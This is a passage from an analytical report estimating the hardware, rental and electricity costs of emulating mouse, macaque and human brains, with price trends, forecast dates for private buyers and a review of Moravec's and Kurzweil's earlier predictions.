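Neuromorphic computers place memory next to many small processors and send messages only when neurons fire. Intel's Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories, has more than enough neurons to emulate a mouse brain but too few synapses, so the emulation would require two such machines. Its neurons are also simpler than five-compartment ones.

SpiNNaker, developed at the University of Manchester, uses large numbers of low-power processors like those in phones. According to Senk and colleagues, running the 77,000-neuron cortex benchmark in real time took 12 boards with 48 chips each, or about 6,400 neurons per board. Its successor, SpiNNaker2, should fit about ten times as much capacity into the same space. At 64,000 neurons per board, emulating a mouse brain would take about 1,100 boards, compared with an optimistic 60 to 250 gaming cards for similarly simple neurons.

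BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, takes the approach furthest, giving each neuron and synapse its own analogue circuit. It runs 10,000 times faster than real time, but one wafer has only 43 million synapses. That is too few for the full benchmark, and emulating a mouse brain would take about 5,000 wafers. An owner couldn't use the extra speed to emulate a larger brain, because each synapse circuit can emulate only one synapse.

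These machines save time and electricity, but private owners are mostly limited by the memory needed to store synapses. The machines are also hard to buy, unlike gaming cards, which computer shops sell. Intel has supplied its neuromorphic chips mainly to research partners, and SpiNNcloud Systems, a company in Dresden, sells SpiNNaker2 machines mainly to institutions.

### Which savings multiply?

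Using 16-bit numbers reduces the memory each synapse needs, and pruning reduces the number of synapses, so the savings multiply. Together they could cut a mouse emulation from 3.5 terabytes to 1.1 if half the synapses were pruned. Reading from one drive would then give a real-time factor of about 110 instead of 350. If 90% of the synapses could be pruned, the mouse would need only 0.22 terabytes, which fits in the ordinary memory of a large workstation, and the emulation might run only a few times slower than real time. A human would still need 170 terabytes. Including learning would raise all these figures two- to threefold.

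Other savings overlap because they remove the same work. Once a human emulation uses event-driven simulation, synapses account for only about 5% of its arithmetic, so pruning them saves almost nothing more. Neuromorphic chips are already event-driven, so their savings include those from event-driven simulation.

| Shortcut | Memory saving | Arithmetic saving | Tested so far | How it combines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
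| Running slowly from drives | None in total, but a mouse needs only gigabytes of fast memory | Equal to the slowdown | Calculation only | Multiplies with pruning and 16-bit numbers |
| Event-driven simulation | None | About 44× for a human | Mostly simple neurons | Multiplies with slow running |
| 16-bit numbers | 1.6×, or 1.2–1.5× with learning | Up to 2× | Similar compression in a fly model | Multiplies with pruning |
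| Pruning | 2–10× | Very little after event-driven simulation | Not in biophysical models | Multiplies with 16-bit numbers |
| Index compression | Up to 1.5×, less on a few machines | None | Randomly wired human-scale model | Overlaps with any compact way of storing synapses |
| Random-rule wiring | 4.6× | None | Randomly wired models | Unusable for a particular brain |
| Stand-in neurons | None | Up to 10× for very detailed neurons | Single cells | Adds to event-driven simulation, which cuts the work for synapses |
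| Distillation | Unknown | Unknown | No brain emulation yet | Replaces all the others |
| Neuromorphic chips | None | Mainly saves time and electricity | Fly brain and cortex benchmark | Overlaps with event-driven simulation |

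## What does the hardware cost, and how fast is it getting cheaper?

An event-driven brain emulation needs memory more than arithmetic, and memory has become much more expensive. In May 2025, a 64-gigabyte kit of DDR5, the ordinary memory in desktop computers, cost $131. By October 2026, the same kit cost $1,245, or about $19 a gigabyte, according to MemRadar's *Crucial 64GB DDR5 5600MHz Price Tracker*. A mouse emulation with five-compartment neurons needs 3.5 terabytes, or 55 of these kits, which would have cost about $7,200 in May 2025 and about $68,000 in October 2026.

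### Prices in late 2026

AI data centres are buying memory faster than manufacturers are adding supply. Ordinary memory and graphics cards both use a type of chip called DRAM. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, worldwide DRAM revenue was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but shipments grew only about 4%. The average price therefore rose about 4.5-fold. Retail prices rose even more. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* put 128 gigabytes of DDR5 at $3,399.

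Large memory modules cost more per gigabyte than small ones, which raises the cost of fitting a whole brain into a few machines. In November, Tokyo shops charged ¥550,000 for a 128-gigabyte kit, or about ¥4,300 a gigabyte, according to AKIBA PC Hotline!'s *DDR5-6000 64GB×2枚組はさらに値上がりし55万円に、16GB×2枚組は6万円を切るモデルが1件のみに減少* (2026). One 32-gigabyte kit still cost less than ¥60,000, or under ¥1,900 a gigabyte. At $3,399 per 128 gigabytes, the memory for a mouse brain emulation would cost about $95,000.

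An ordinary desktop has only two or four memory slots, so 3.5 terabytes of memory would require a server. The shortage has also tripled the cost of high-memory server nodes, and some manufacturers have raised prices by up to 45% months after customers signed contracts, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*.

Graphics card prices have followed. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has a list price of $1,999, but in mid-November the cheapest one at the online retailer Newegg cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. A week earlier, TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP* reported one on Amazon for $7,680. The next card down, the RTX 5080, has a list price of $999, but at the end of the month Kampman (2026) recommended one at $1,799 as a bargain in *This $1799 MSI RTX 5080 is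 the cheapest we've seen all week*. Someone building a $3,000 gaming PC around that card would have $1,200 left for everything else, including $580 for 32 gigabytes of memory.

| Hardware | Price | Memory | Price per gigabyte | 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 kit | $1,245 | 64 GB | $19 | none |
| RTX 5080 | $1,799 | 16 GB | $112 | 31 billion |
| RTX 5090 | $6,599 | 32 GB | $206 | 16 billion |
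| H100 | $26,000 (2025) | 80 GB | $325 | 2.6 billion |

Even at these prices, a gaming card provides six to twelve times as much 32-bit arithmetic per dollar as an H100. Buyers pay extra for the H100's faster memory, its links to other chips and its matrix units, which brain models can hardly use.

Small desktop machines with a lot of shared memory fall between ordinary memory and graphics cards. Nvidia launched one, built around its GB10 chip, for $3,999 in October 2025. Its processor and graphics units share 128 gigabytes of memory, of which about 119 are usable. A mouse emulation would therefore need 30 of these machines, which would have cost about $120,000 even at the launch price.

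### What would a brain cost today?

The table gives the cost of buying enough hardware to run the five-compartment model in real time, at one spike per neuron per second. It leaves out servers and networking. It also leaves out long-term plasticity, which would roughly double the memory needed.

| What the buyer pays for | Mouse | Macaque | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, time-driven, on H100s | $7 million | $420 million | $5.4 billion |
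| Arithmetic, event-driven, on H100s | $100,000 | $9 million | $120 million |
| Memory capacity, on H100s | $1.1 million | $68 million | $880 million |
| Arithmetic, event-driven, on RTX 5080s | $9,000 | $750,000 | $10 million |
| Memory capacity, DDR5 at $20 a gigabyte | $70,000 | $4 million | $54 million |

With event-driven software, memory for all three animals costs seven to eleven times as much as arithmetic if the hardware is H100s, and five to eight times as much if it is gaming cards and ordinary memory. With time-driven software, arithmetic costs about six times as much as memory. Time-driven software also needs so much bandwidth that emulating a mouse brain would take 12,000 H100s, costing over $300 million.

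Large simulations support the finding about memory. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an earlier paper on the human-scale Fudan model, reports that each GPU's memory determined how many neurons it could hold. The 14,012 GPUs took 65 seconds to simulate one second of activity at an average of 7 spikes per neuron, and ran far below their peak speed and bandwidth.

The memory in the last row of the table is by far the cheapest way to hold a brain, but a server using ordinary memory would run a mouse emulation about seven times slower than real time. At that speed, one or two RTX 5080s could do the arithmetic, so nearly all the money would be spent on memory. The same would be true of a human emulation spread over about 770 such servers.

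### Renting by the hour

Renting avoids the purchase price, but rents have risen too. At $2 an hour per H100, the central estimate of 20,000 chips for a human emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those rates, a human emulation would cost about $55,000 to $71,000 an hour.

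If emulating a mouse takes a thousandth as much hardware as emulating a human, as Sandberg and Bostrom assumed, it would cost about $55 an hour at the transaction rate, or $40 at the older rate. Many people could afford that for an afternoon. The synapse counts used in the five-compartment model imply that a mouse needs about 1/770 as much hardware as a human, which raises the cost at the transaction rate to $71 an hour.

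| At $2.74 per H100 per hour | Mouse | Macaque | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, with pruning and 16-bit numbers | 26 | 1,500 | 20,000 |
| Cost per hour | $71 | $4,100 | $55,000 |
| H100s, without either | 44 | 2,600 | 34,000 |
| Cost per hour | $120 | $7,100 | $93,000 |
| Running time for $1,000 | 8–14 hours | 8–15 minutes | 39–66 seconds |

Only the chip counts with pruning include long-term plasticity. Renting 44 H100s to run a mouse emulation continuously would cost about $88,000 a month. For long runs, buying the chips makes more sense, since thirteen months of rent on an H100 equals its purchase price, excluding electricity and the server.

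The H100 is also a poor choice for someone who mainly needs memory. The next table shows what it would cost to rent 3.5 terabytes of memory on different chips. The H200 rate and the higher rate for the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, come from a price list in Mills's (2026) *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*. The lower rates come from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which tracks two online marketplaces.

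| Chip | Memory | Rent per hour | Chips for a mouse | Cost per hour for a mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | $2.74 | 44 | $120 |
| H200 | 141 GB | $3.62 | 25 | $91 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | $1.46–$2.19 | 37 | $54–$81 |
| A800 (older data-centre card) | 80 GB | $0.47 | 44 | $21 |
| GB10 (small desktop machine) | 119 GB | $0.37 | 30 | $11 |

Nobody could rent a machine large enough to emulate a mouse brain at the two lowest rates, because overfeed.news found only two offers of A800s and five of GB10s on the day of the survey. Machines on such marketplaces also belong to different owners in different places, so an emulation spread across them would have to send its spikes over the internet.

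Supply is a bigger problem for larger brains. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a September review of GPU rental companies, that "GPU supply has gone to zero." A customer looking for 20,000 H100s would be competing with AI companies for long contracts, and the going rate for a few chips is a poor guide to what that customer would pay.

### Electricity

In the cortex benchmark, an RTX 4090 used 0.074 microjoules per synaptic event. A mouse brain with 2 × 10¹¹ synapses and one spike per neuron per second has 2 × 10¹¹ synaptic events a second, so emulating it would take about 15 kilowatts. Emulating a macaque brain would take about 1 megawatt, and a human brain about 13 megawatts.

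These estimates leave out the energy a card uses to update neurons that are not firing. Scaling the benchmark by neuron count instead gives 65 kilowatts for a mouse and 79 megawatts for a human. The true figures are probably in between, though five-compartment neurons would need more energy than the benchmark's simple ones. The chips' power ratings give a similar result. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 would draw up to 14 megawatts, not counting cooling.

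The main electrical connection to an American house can typically deliver 24 to 48 kilowatts, and the average household uses about 1.2. A mouse emulation drawing 15 kilowatts could therefore run at home, but it would need its own heavy wiring and would give off as much heat as ten electric heaters. A human emulation would use as much power as about 10,000 average homes, which is roughly 600,000 times the 20 or so watts a living human brain uses.

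At 18 cents a kilowatt-hour, about the average American household rate, electricity for the mouse emulation would cost $2.70 an hour. That is much less than the rent for 44 H100s, but continuous use would bring the bill to $1,900 a month, nearly twice the $1,000 monthly budget, and to about $70,000 over three years, as much as the memory costs today. Electricity for a human emulation would cost about $2,300 an hour at the same rate, although a customer that large would probably pay less per kilowatt-hour.

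Running an emulation slowly makes it easier to power but no cheaper per simulated day. At a tenth of real-time speed, a mouse emulation would draw about 1.5 kilowatts, which an ordinary wall socket can supply. But each simulated day would take ten days to run and still use about 355 kilowatt-hours, or $64 of electricity. The true figure would be higher, because memory and idle processors would draw power throughout the longer run.

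### How fast has hardware been getting cheaper?

Epoch AI published the most thorough study of graphics chip prices in 2022, covering 470 models released between 2006 and 2021. It found that the 32-bit FLOP/s a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). For chips that researchers used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but that estimate came from only 26 chips and had a wider interval of 1.54 to 3.13. Epoch AI suspected that the faster rate was partly due to laboratories becoming more willing to buy better chips, and recommended a long-run doubling time of about 2.5 years.

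In a newer analysis of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. After a decade, a dollar would buy about 59 times as much performance at this rate, but only 17 times as much at the older rate.

| What doubled | Doubling time (years) | Growth in ten years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar, all graphics chips, 2006–2021 | 2.5 | 17× | Epoch AI |
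| 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar, machine-learning chips, same period | 2.1 | 29× | Epoch AI |
| 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar, best-value chip each month | 2.95 | 10× | Epoch AI |
| Performance per dollar, AI chips sold 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 59× | Epoch AI |
| Memory size and bandwidth of Nvidia data-centre chips | 3.3–3.4 | 8× | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| FLOP/s per watt, graphics chips | 3–4 | 6–10× | Sun and colleagues, cited by Epoch AI |

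The memory row is per chip, not per dollar, and chips have become more expensive. The same caution applies to the finding in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) that 16-bit speed per chip grew 36% a year.

Ordinary memory has recently become more expensive. The median price of the 64-gigabyte kit that MemRadar tracks was $178 in 2024 and $184 in 2025, then rose about sevenfold. At the rate of improvement Sandberg and Bostrom assumed for memory, the price would take about four years to return to its earlier level. If memory per dollar improved only as fast as the memory on Nvidia's chips, it would take nine years.

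Energy efficiency has improved slowly as well. The cortex benchmark results for the RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 4090 imply that energy per synaptic event halved every 2.3 years. With the less efficient of the two programs tested on the RTX 4090, the halving time was 3.2 years, in line with the general trend. Efficiency would have to improve about 850-fold for a human emulation to draw as little power as a mouse emulation would today.

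### Why private buyers may see slower progress

The 1.7-year doubling time is based on the chips AI companies bought, and much of the gain came from switching to new chips, not from falling prices for existing ones. Performance per dollar on the H100 and its sister chip rose only 25% in almost three years. Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, but Nvidia sells it mainly in racks of 72 that cost millions of dollars. Epoch AI also valued Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, a price no private buyer can get.

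The measure also favours AI because it uses each chip's peak speed, which comes from the matrix units. It covers only three years, ending in December 2025, before most of the recent price increases. Over that period, performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

Gaming cards, which individuals can buy, have improved much less. Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 in October 2022 at $1,599, which works out to 52 billion 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar. At list price, the RTX 5090, released in early 2025, offers the same, and the RTX 5080 about 9% more. At November 2026 prices, the RTX 5090 offers 16 billion and the RTX 5080 offers 31 billion, which is 40% to 70% less than the RTX 4090 offered at launch. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, performance per dollar would have tripled over that period. Memory per dollar has fallen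 by about as much as performance per dollar.

### Will prices come down again?

One argument that prices will fall is that they mostly reflect scarcity. *In a troubling sign, Nvidia RTX 50 series prices jump* (Khullar, 2026) reports that memory modules for Nvidia's latest cards cost about $20 each. An RTX 5090 has sixteen of them, so they account for only $320 of a card that sells for $6,599. Memory prices have also spiked before. They more than doubled between 2016 and 2018, then fell back in 2019 once supply caught up. If DDR5 returned to its May 2025 price, the memory for a mouse emulation would cost about a tenth of what it does now, without any technical progress.

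But new memory factories take years to build, and private buyers have to outbid AI data centres for what the existing ones produce. TechSpot found that the price of even Nvidia's entry-level RTX 5050 rose from $310 to $420 in one month in the United States. The card cost an average of 41% more than its list price across the ten countries surveyed.

There are also reasons to expect slower progress after the shortage ends. Khullar reports that TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, has been raising the price of its wafers, the silicon discs it cuts into chips. If a wafer's price rises as fast as the number of transistors on it, each transistor costs as much as before. Memory is also hard to shrink, because each DRAM cell stores its bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, which can't easily be made smaller without losing the charge. Some of the fastest recent gains in AI chips came from using numbers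 with fewer bits and larger matrix units, which do little to speed up a brain model.

For private buyers, 2.5 years is a more reasonable doubling time for arithmetic per dollar than 1.7 years, because it is based on fifteen years of prices for chips that include gaming cards, and on the 32-bit arithmetic that brain models use. Even 2.5 years may be optimistic, given the last four years. For memory per dollar, a doubling time of three years or more fits the evidence better, though prices may have a one-off drop when the shortage ends.

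Second-hand data-centre chips could help private owners more than either trend. An A800 has as much memory as an H100 but rents for about a sixth of the price, because AI companies prefer newer chips. As those companies replace their H100s, more memory could reach the second-hand market. But even old chips are currently in strong demand. In one week of November, the lowest rent for an A100, which is similar to the A800, doubled to $0.53 an hour, according to overfeed.news.

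## When could an individual run a mouse, a monkey or a human?

If a dollar buys twice as much memory every two and a half years, a person with $10,000 could afford the hardware for a mouse emulation in about 2033, a macaque emulation in about 2048 and a human emulation in about 2057. Nobody has yet emulated the brain of any of the three, and the first emulations could come before or after the hardware becomes affordable.

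The dates come from one formula:

year = 2026 + doubling time × log₂(cost today ÷ budget)

The logarithm is the number of times the cost must halve to fit the budget. For a mouse emulation on a budget of $10,000, the steps are:

1. Enough memory for a mouse emulation with five-compartment neurons costs about $70,000 at late-2026 prices.
2. $70,000 ÷ $10,000 = 7, so the cost must fall sevenfold.
3. log₂ 7 = 2.8, or slightly less than three halvings.
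4. At 2.5 years per halving, that takes 7 years, which gives 2033.

The formula uses the cost of memory or arithmetic, whichever is higher. The cheapest suitable machine holds the whole emulation in ordinary memory, uses gaming cards for the arithmetic, and runs about seven times slower than real time. At that speed, the memory costs $70,000 for a mouse and $54 million for a human, while the arithmetic costs only about $1,300 and $1.4 million. The price of arithmetic has also been falling faster than that of memory, so memory will probably remain the larger expense.

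### Dates for three budgets

| Brain and cost today | Budget | Halvings needed | Doubling every 1.7 years | Every 2.5 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, $70,000 | $3,000 | 4.5 | 2034 | 2037 | 2044 |
| | $10,000 | 2.8 | 2031 | 2033 | 2037 |
| | $100,000 | none | now | now | now |
| Macaque, $4 million | $3,000 | 10.4 | 2044 | 2052 | 2068 |
| | $10,000 | 8.6 | 2041 | 2048 | 2061 |
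| | $100,000 | 5.3 | 2035 | 2039 | 2047 |
| Human, $54 million | $3,000 | 14.1 | 2050 | 2061 | 2083 |
| | $10,000 | 12.4 | 2047 | 2057 | 2076 |
| | $100,000 | 9.1 | 2041 | 2049 | 2062 |

The 1.7-year column uses the rate that Epoch AI found for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. A comparison over a longer period gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as fast, a 37-fold improvement in speed per dollar in about nine years. However, those speeds come mostly from matrix units, which brain models can hardly use.

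The 2.5-year column follows the long-run trend for graphics chips. The 4-year column is a cautious case. Memory on Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled slightly faster than that, every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Because memory determines the cost, the most likely dates fall between the last two columns. With a doubling time of 3.3 years, $10,000 would be enough to run a mouse in 2035 and a human in 2067.

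All these dates assume that the buyer spends the entire budget on memory. Someone who spends half of it on the server, the graphics cards and everything else must wait for the price of memory to halve once more. A club with $100,000 that split its budget this way could not quite afford to run a mouse today.

The formula also assumes that prices fall smoothly, which they have not done lately. Ordinary memory cost about ten times as much in October 2026 as in May 2025. At May 2025 prices, $10,000 already covered the memory for a mouse, and the formula would have given a date of about 2048 for a human instead of 2057. If the shortage ended and prices returned to that level, most of the dates would be 6, 8 or 13 years earlier, depending on the doubling time.

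Running an emulation in real time pushes the dates later instead, because it requires the fast memory attached to processors. On an H100, this costs about 16 times as much per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so the price must halve four more times, which adds 7, 10 or 16 years for doubling times of 1.7, 2.5 and 4 years. The next table compares the three cases for a buyer with $10,000, and each cell gives the dates for those three doubling times.

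| Hardware | Mouse | Macaque | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory at its May 2025 price | now | 2035, 2039, 2048 | 2042, 2049, 2063 |
| Ordinary memory at its late-2026 price | 2031, 2033, 2037 | 2041, 2048, 2061 | 2047, 2057, 2076 |
| H100s, running in real time | 2038, 2043, 2053 | 2048, 2058, 2077 | 2054, 2067, 2092 |

An individual could run a mouse emulation today, probably for well under $10,000, by using a solid-state drive and accepting a speed about 350 times slower than real time.

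### What could someone rent for $1,000 a month?

Renting lets a person use a machine that she could never afford to buy, but only briefly. The table shows how long she could run a brain emulation at real-time speed for $1,000 a month, starting from the October 2026 rent for H100s. With 16-bit numbers and half the synapses pruned, she could run it for about three times as long, or about one and a half times as long if the emulation could also form long-term memories.

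| Brain time for $1,000 a month | Mouse | Macaque | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8 hours | 8 minutes | 39 seconds |
| 2036, doubling every 4 years | 47 hours | 48 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 2036, doubling every 2.5 years | 130 hours | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
| 2036, doubling every 1.7 years | 490 hours | 8 hours | 38 minutes |
| 2046, doubling every 4 years | 270 hours | 5 hours | 21 minutes |
| 2046, doubling every 2.5 years | all month | 36 hours | 3 hours |
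| 2046, doubling every 1.7 years | all month | 490 hours | 37 hours |

A renter could first afford to run a mouse emulation all month at about the same time as a human emulation for an hour, in 2037, 2042 or 2052, because a month has about 730 hours and a human emulation needs about 770 times as many chips as a mouse emulation. She could not run a human emulation continuously on $1,000 a month until 2053, 2066 or 2090.

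These figures assume that rents fall as fast as the price of computing, although rents have recently risen. For someone who mainly wants to run a mouse, buying hardware is already competitive with renting it. Three years of rent at $1,000 a month comes to $36,000, which would buy half the memory a mouse needs. If the amount of memory a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, $36,000 would buy all of it by about 2028.

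### What holds whatever the starting price?

Today's prices affect every date in the tables but not the gaps between animals. A human emulation needs 770 times as much memory as a mouse emulation, or 1,000 times as much by Sandberg and Bostrom's scaling, so it becomes affordable about ten doublings later. Ten doublings take 17 years at the fastest rate, 25 at the middle rate and 40 at the slowest. The gap between macaque and human is nearer three doublings if a macaque has 14% as many synapses as a human, as Sandberg and Bostrom assumed, and nearer four if the two species have the same number of synapses per neuron. At the same three rates, that gap is 5 to 6 years, 7 to 9 years and 11 to 15 years.

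A tenfold error in any factor of the cost estimate moves a date by 3.3 doubling times. A budget ten times larger makes the date earlier by the same amount. The table shows how far some of the known uncertainties would move the dates.

| Change | Effect on memory | Every 1.7 years | Every 2.5 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any tenfold underestimate | 10× | 6 years later | 8 years later | 13 years later |
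| A human has 10¹⁵ synapses, not 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 6× | 4 years later | 6 years later | 10 years later |
| A mouse has 10¹² synapses, not 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 4.5× | 4 years later | 5 years later | 9 years later |
| The emulation can form long-term memories | 2× | 2 years later | 2.5 years later | 4 years later |
| Half the synapses pruned, 16-bit numbers | a third | 3 years earlier | 4 years earlier | 7 years earlier |
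| Any tenfold saving in memory | a tenth | 6 years earlier | 8 years earlier | 13 years earlier |

Because each effect multiplies the cost, the delays can be added together. At a doubling time of 2.5 years, the date for running a human emulation on $10,000 would move from 2057 to 2066 if the emulation had 10¹⁵ synapses and could learn. Pruning, 16-bit numbers and a return to the memory prices of May 2025 would bring the date forward to 2045.

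The doubling time matters far more for a human than for a mouse. On a $10,000 budget, the three rates give dates from 2031 to 2037 for running a mouse and from 2047 to 2076 for running a human. A better price survey would therefore greatly improve the mouse estimate, while the human estimate depends mostly on how quickly memory gets cheaper over the next several decades.

### How much would more biological detail add?

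Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimates that emulating a brain at the electrophysiology level takes 10,000 times as much arithmetic as emulating it as a spiking network. If arithmetic determined the cost at both levels, this would add 13.3 doublings, or 23, 33 or 53 years depending on the doubling time. But its memory estimate rises only from 8,000 to 10,000 terabytes, because a model with more compartments still has the same number of synapses.

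More detail can therefore add little to the cost at first. In the slow human emulation, the arithmetic could grow nearly fortyfold before it cost as much as the memory. After that, each tenfold increase in arithmetic delays the date by the full 6, 8 or 13 years. The table shows this for a human emulation on $10,000, running seven times slower than real time at every level of detail.

| Level of detail | What determines the cost | Cost today | Every 1.7 years | Every 2.5 years | Every 4 years |
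|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple point neurons | Memory | $27 million | 2045 | 2054 | 2072 |
| Five compartments per neuron | Memory | $54 million | 2047 | 2057 | 2076 |
| 500 compartments per neuron | Arithmetic | $140 million | 2049 | 2060 | 2081 |
| Roadmap's electrophysiology level | Arithmetic | $46 billion | 2064 | 2081 | 2115 |
| Roadmap's metabolome level | Arithmetic | $46 trillion | 2081 | 2106 | 2154 |

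Choosing between point neurons and neurons with 500 compartments changes the date by only four to nine years. This is reassuring, because much of the debate about neuron models is about choices between those two levels of detail. The roadmap's electrophysiology level is far more detailed, with about 10,000 compartments per neuron. No price trend is likely to last a century, so the latest dates in the table mainly show that a private person could not expect to run the corresponding models on anything like today's chips.

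Better software can remove some of the delay, but only if it reduces the larger of two costs, arithmetic or memory. At the electrophysiology level, a tenfold saving in arithmetic would bring the middle date forward from 2081 to 2073. The same saving would not change the date for the five-compartment model, because its cost depends on memory. A tenfold saving in memory, for example from pruning 90% of the synapses, would bring that date forward from 2057 to 2049. Undoing the roadmap's ten-thousandfold increase in arithmetic would take four independent tenfold savings.

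### Earlier forecasts of a $1,000 brain

For decades, researchers have predicted when a personal computer would match a human brain, but they have meant very different things by "match". *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, lists estimates of the brain's computing power from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. At a doubling time of 2.5 years, computers would take 133 years to progress from the lowest estimate to the highest.

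The highest estimate treats protein units inside a cell's internal scaffolding as bits that switch every nanosecond. One of the approaches that gives much lower numbers starts from the retina, whose job engineers know how to program. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it to make one of the best-known forecasts. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

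1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue played chess with the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to a task as unnatural as chess. The check is weak because Moravec had no independent way to measure that fraction.

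Moravec expected machines with this much power to cost $1,000 in the 2020s. He chose that price because he thought machines with humanlike abilities would make economic sense only once they cost less than people. His estimate assumes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, not emulations. It allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which he called "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron". Simulating a five-compartment neuron takes 3.45 million FLOP/s, thousands of times more.

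His forecast of computing speed has held up well. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, found that prices were fairly consistent with his curve, at about $3 per billion FLOP/s compared with the $1 it implied. Under the conversion she used from instructions to FLOP/s, Moravec's target is about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. At its 2022 launch price, Nvidia's RTX 4090 provided 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000. The best value in late 2026 is lower, at about 3 × 10¹³, because graphics cards have become more expensive. The conversion is rough, though. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the ratio between the two measures varied at least a hundredfold between computers.

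Moravec's memory forecast was wrong. He allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, which costs about $2 million today. He had noticed that computers tended to have about one megabyte of memory for every million instructions a second, and he expected buyers to keep to that ratio. An RTX 5080 has only one megabyte for every 3.5 billion FLOP/s. If memory per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, 100 terabytes will not cost $1,000 until about 2053.

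Moravec's estimate of the brain's power also rose. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalled starting in the 1970s with 10¹² operations a second, based on counts of switching operations. In the 1980s, he raised this to 10¹³ by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons. Scaling by volume instead gave 10¹⁴. The expected date hardly changed, because computing prices fell faster in the 1990s than he had assumed. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 machine to reach his target by 2020 or 2030, and in 2004 he expected a $1,000 machine to reach the higher target by about 2030.

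Ray Kurzweil set a higher target and assumed much faster progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that a "functional simulation" of every brain region would take 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and that $1,000 would buy this in about 2023. Like Moravec's number, this is for a program that does what the brain's regions do without copying their neurons. Kurzweil gave 10¹⁹ calculations a second for a model that includes the important behaviour of every neuron and connection. That is close to the time-driven requirement for the five-compartment model, though he assumed fewer synapses and much more activity in each.

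He also published the formula behind the date. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The year appears in an exponent inside another exponent, so the doubling time shrinks, from about 1.1 years in 2005 to 0.9 in 2023. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) had based this acceleration on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. He found that computing per dollar doubled every three years until 1950, then every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

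The acceleration did not continue. For 2026, the formula predicts about 10¹⁷ calculations a second for $1,000, roughly 3,500 times what an RTX 5080 provides per $1,000. For each target, the table assumes that computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, starting from late-2026 prices. It covers only the arithmetic needed to run in real time, not memory.

| Target | Operations per second | Forecast for $1,000 | At a 2.5-year doubling time |
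|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, matching groups of neurons | 10¹⁴ instructions | 2020s | first reached in about 2022 |
| Kurzweil's 2005 appendix, functional simulation | 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2047 |
| Five-compartment human emulation, event-driven | 3 × 10¹⁷ | none | 2059 |
| Kurzweil's 2005 appendix, every neuron and connection | 10¹⁹ | about 2031, from his formula | 2072 |

Kurzweil's own later figures also fall short of the 2023 forecast. In an interview published as Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, he said the leading machine on his chart, which runs to 2023, performs 130 billion calculations a second per dollar. That is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, about an eightieth of the forecast. An excerpt in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* gives 500 billion per dollar, a twentieth of the forecast.

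By then, Kurzweil had also lowered the target a hundredfold. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blogger's review of his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he now puts the brain's capacity at 10¹⁴ calculations a second, the same as Moravec's estimate. By that standard, $1,000 bought enough computing power in 2023. But with a doubling time of 2.5 years, lowering the target that much brings the date forward by 17 years. The last two points on the book's price chart are also Google chips that customers could lease but not buy, according to the review.

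## How long would only institutions be able to run them?

If computing power is the last obstacle to a human emulation, someone with $10,000 would wait 11 to 66 years after an institution runs the first one. If the last obstacle is scanning or neuroscience, hardware will keep getting cheaper while researchers finish their work, and there could be little or no wait. The evidence so far favours the second case, most clearly for small animals and mice.

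### If hardware is the last obstacle

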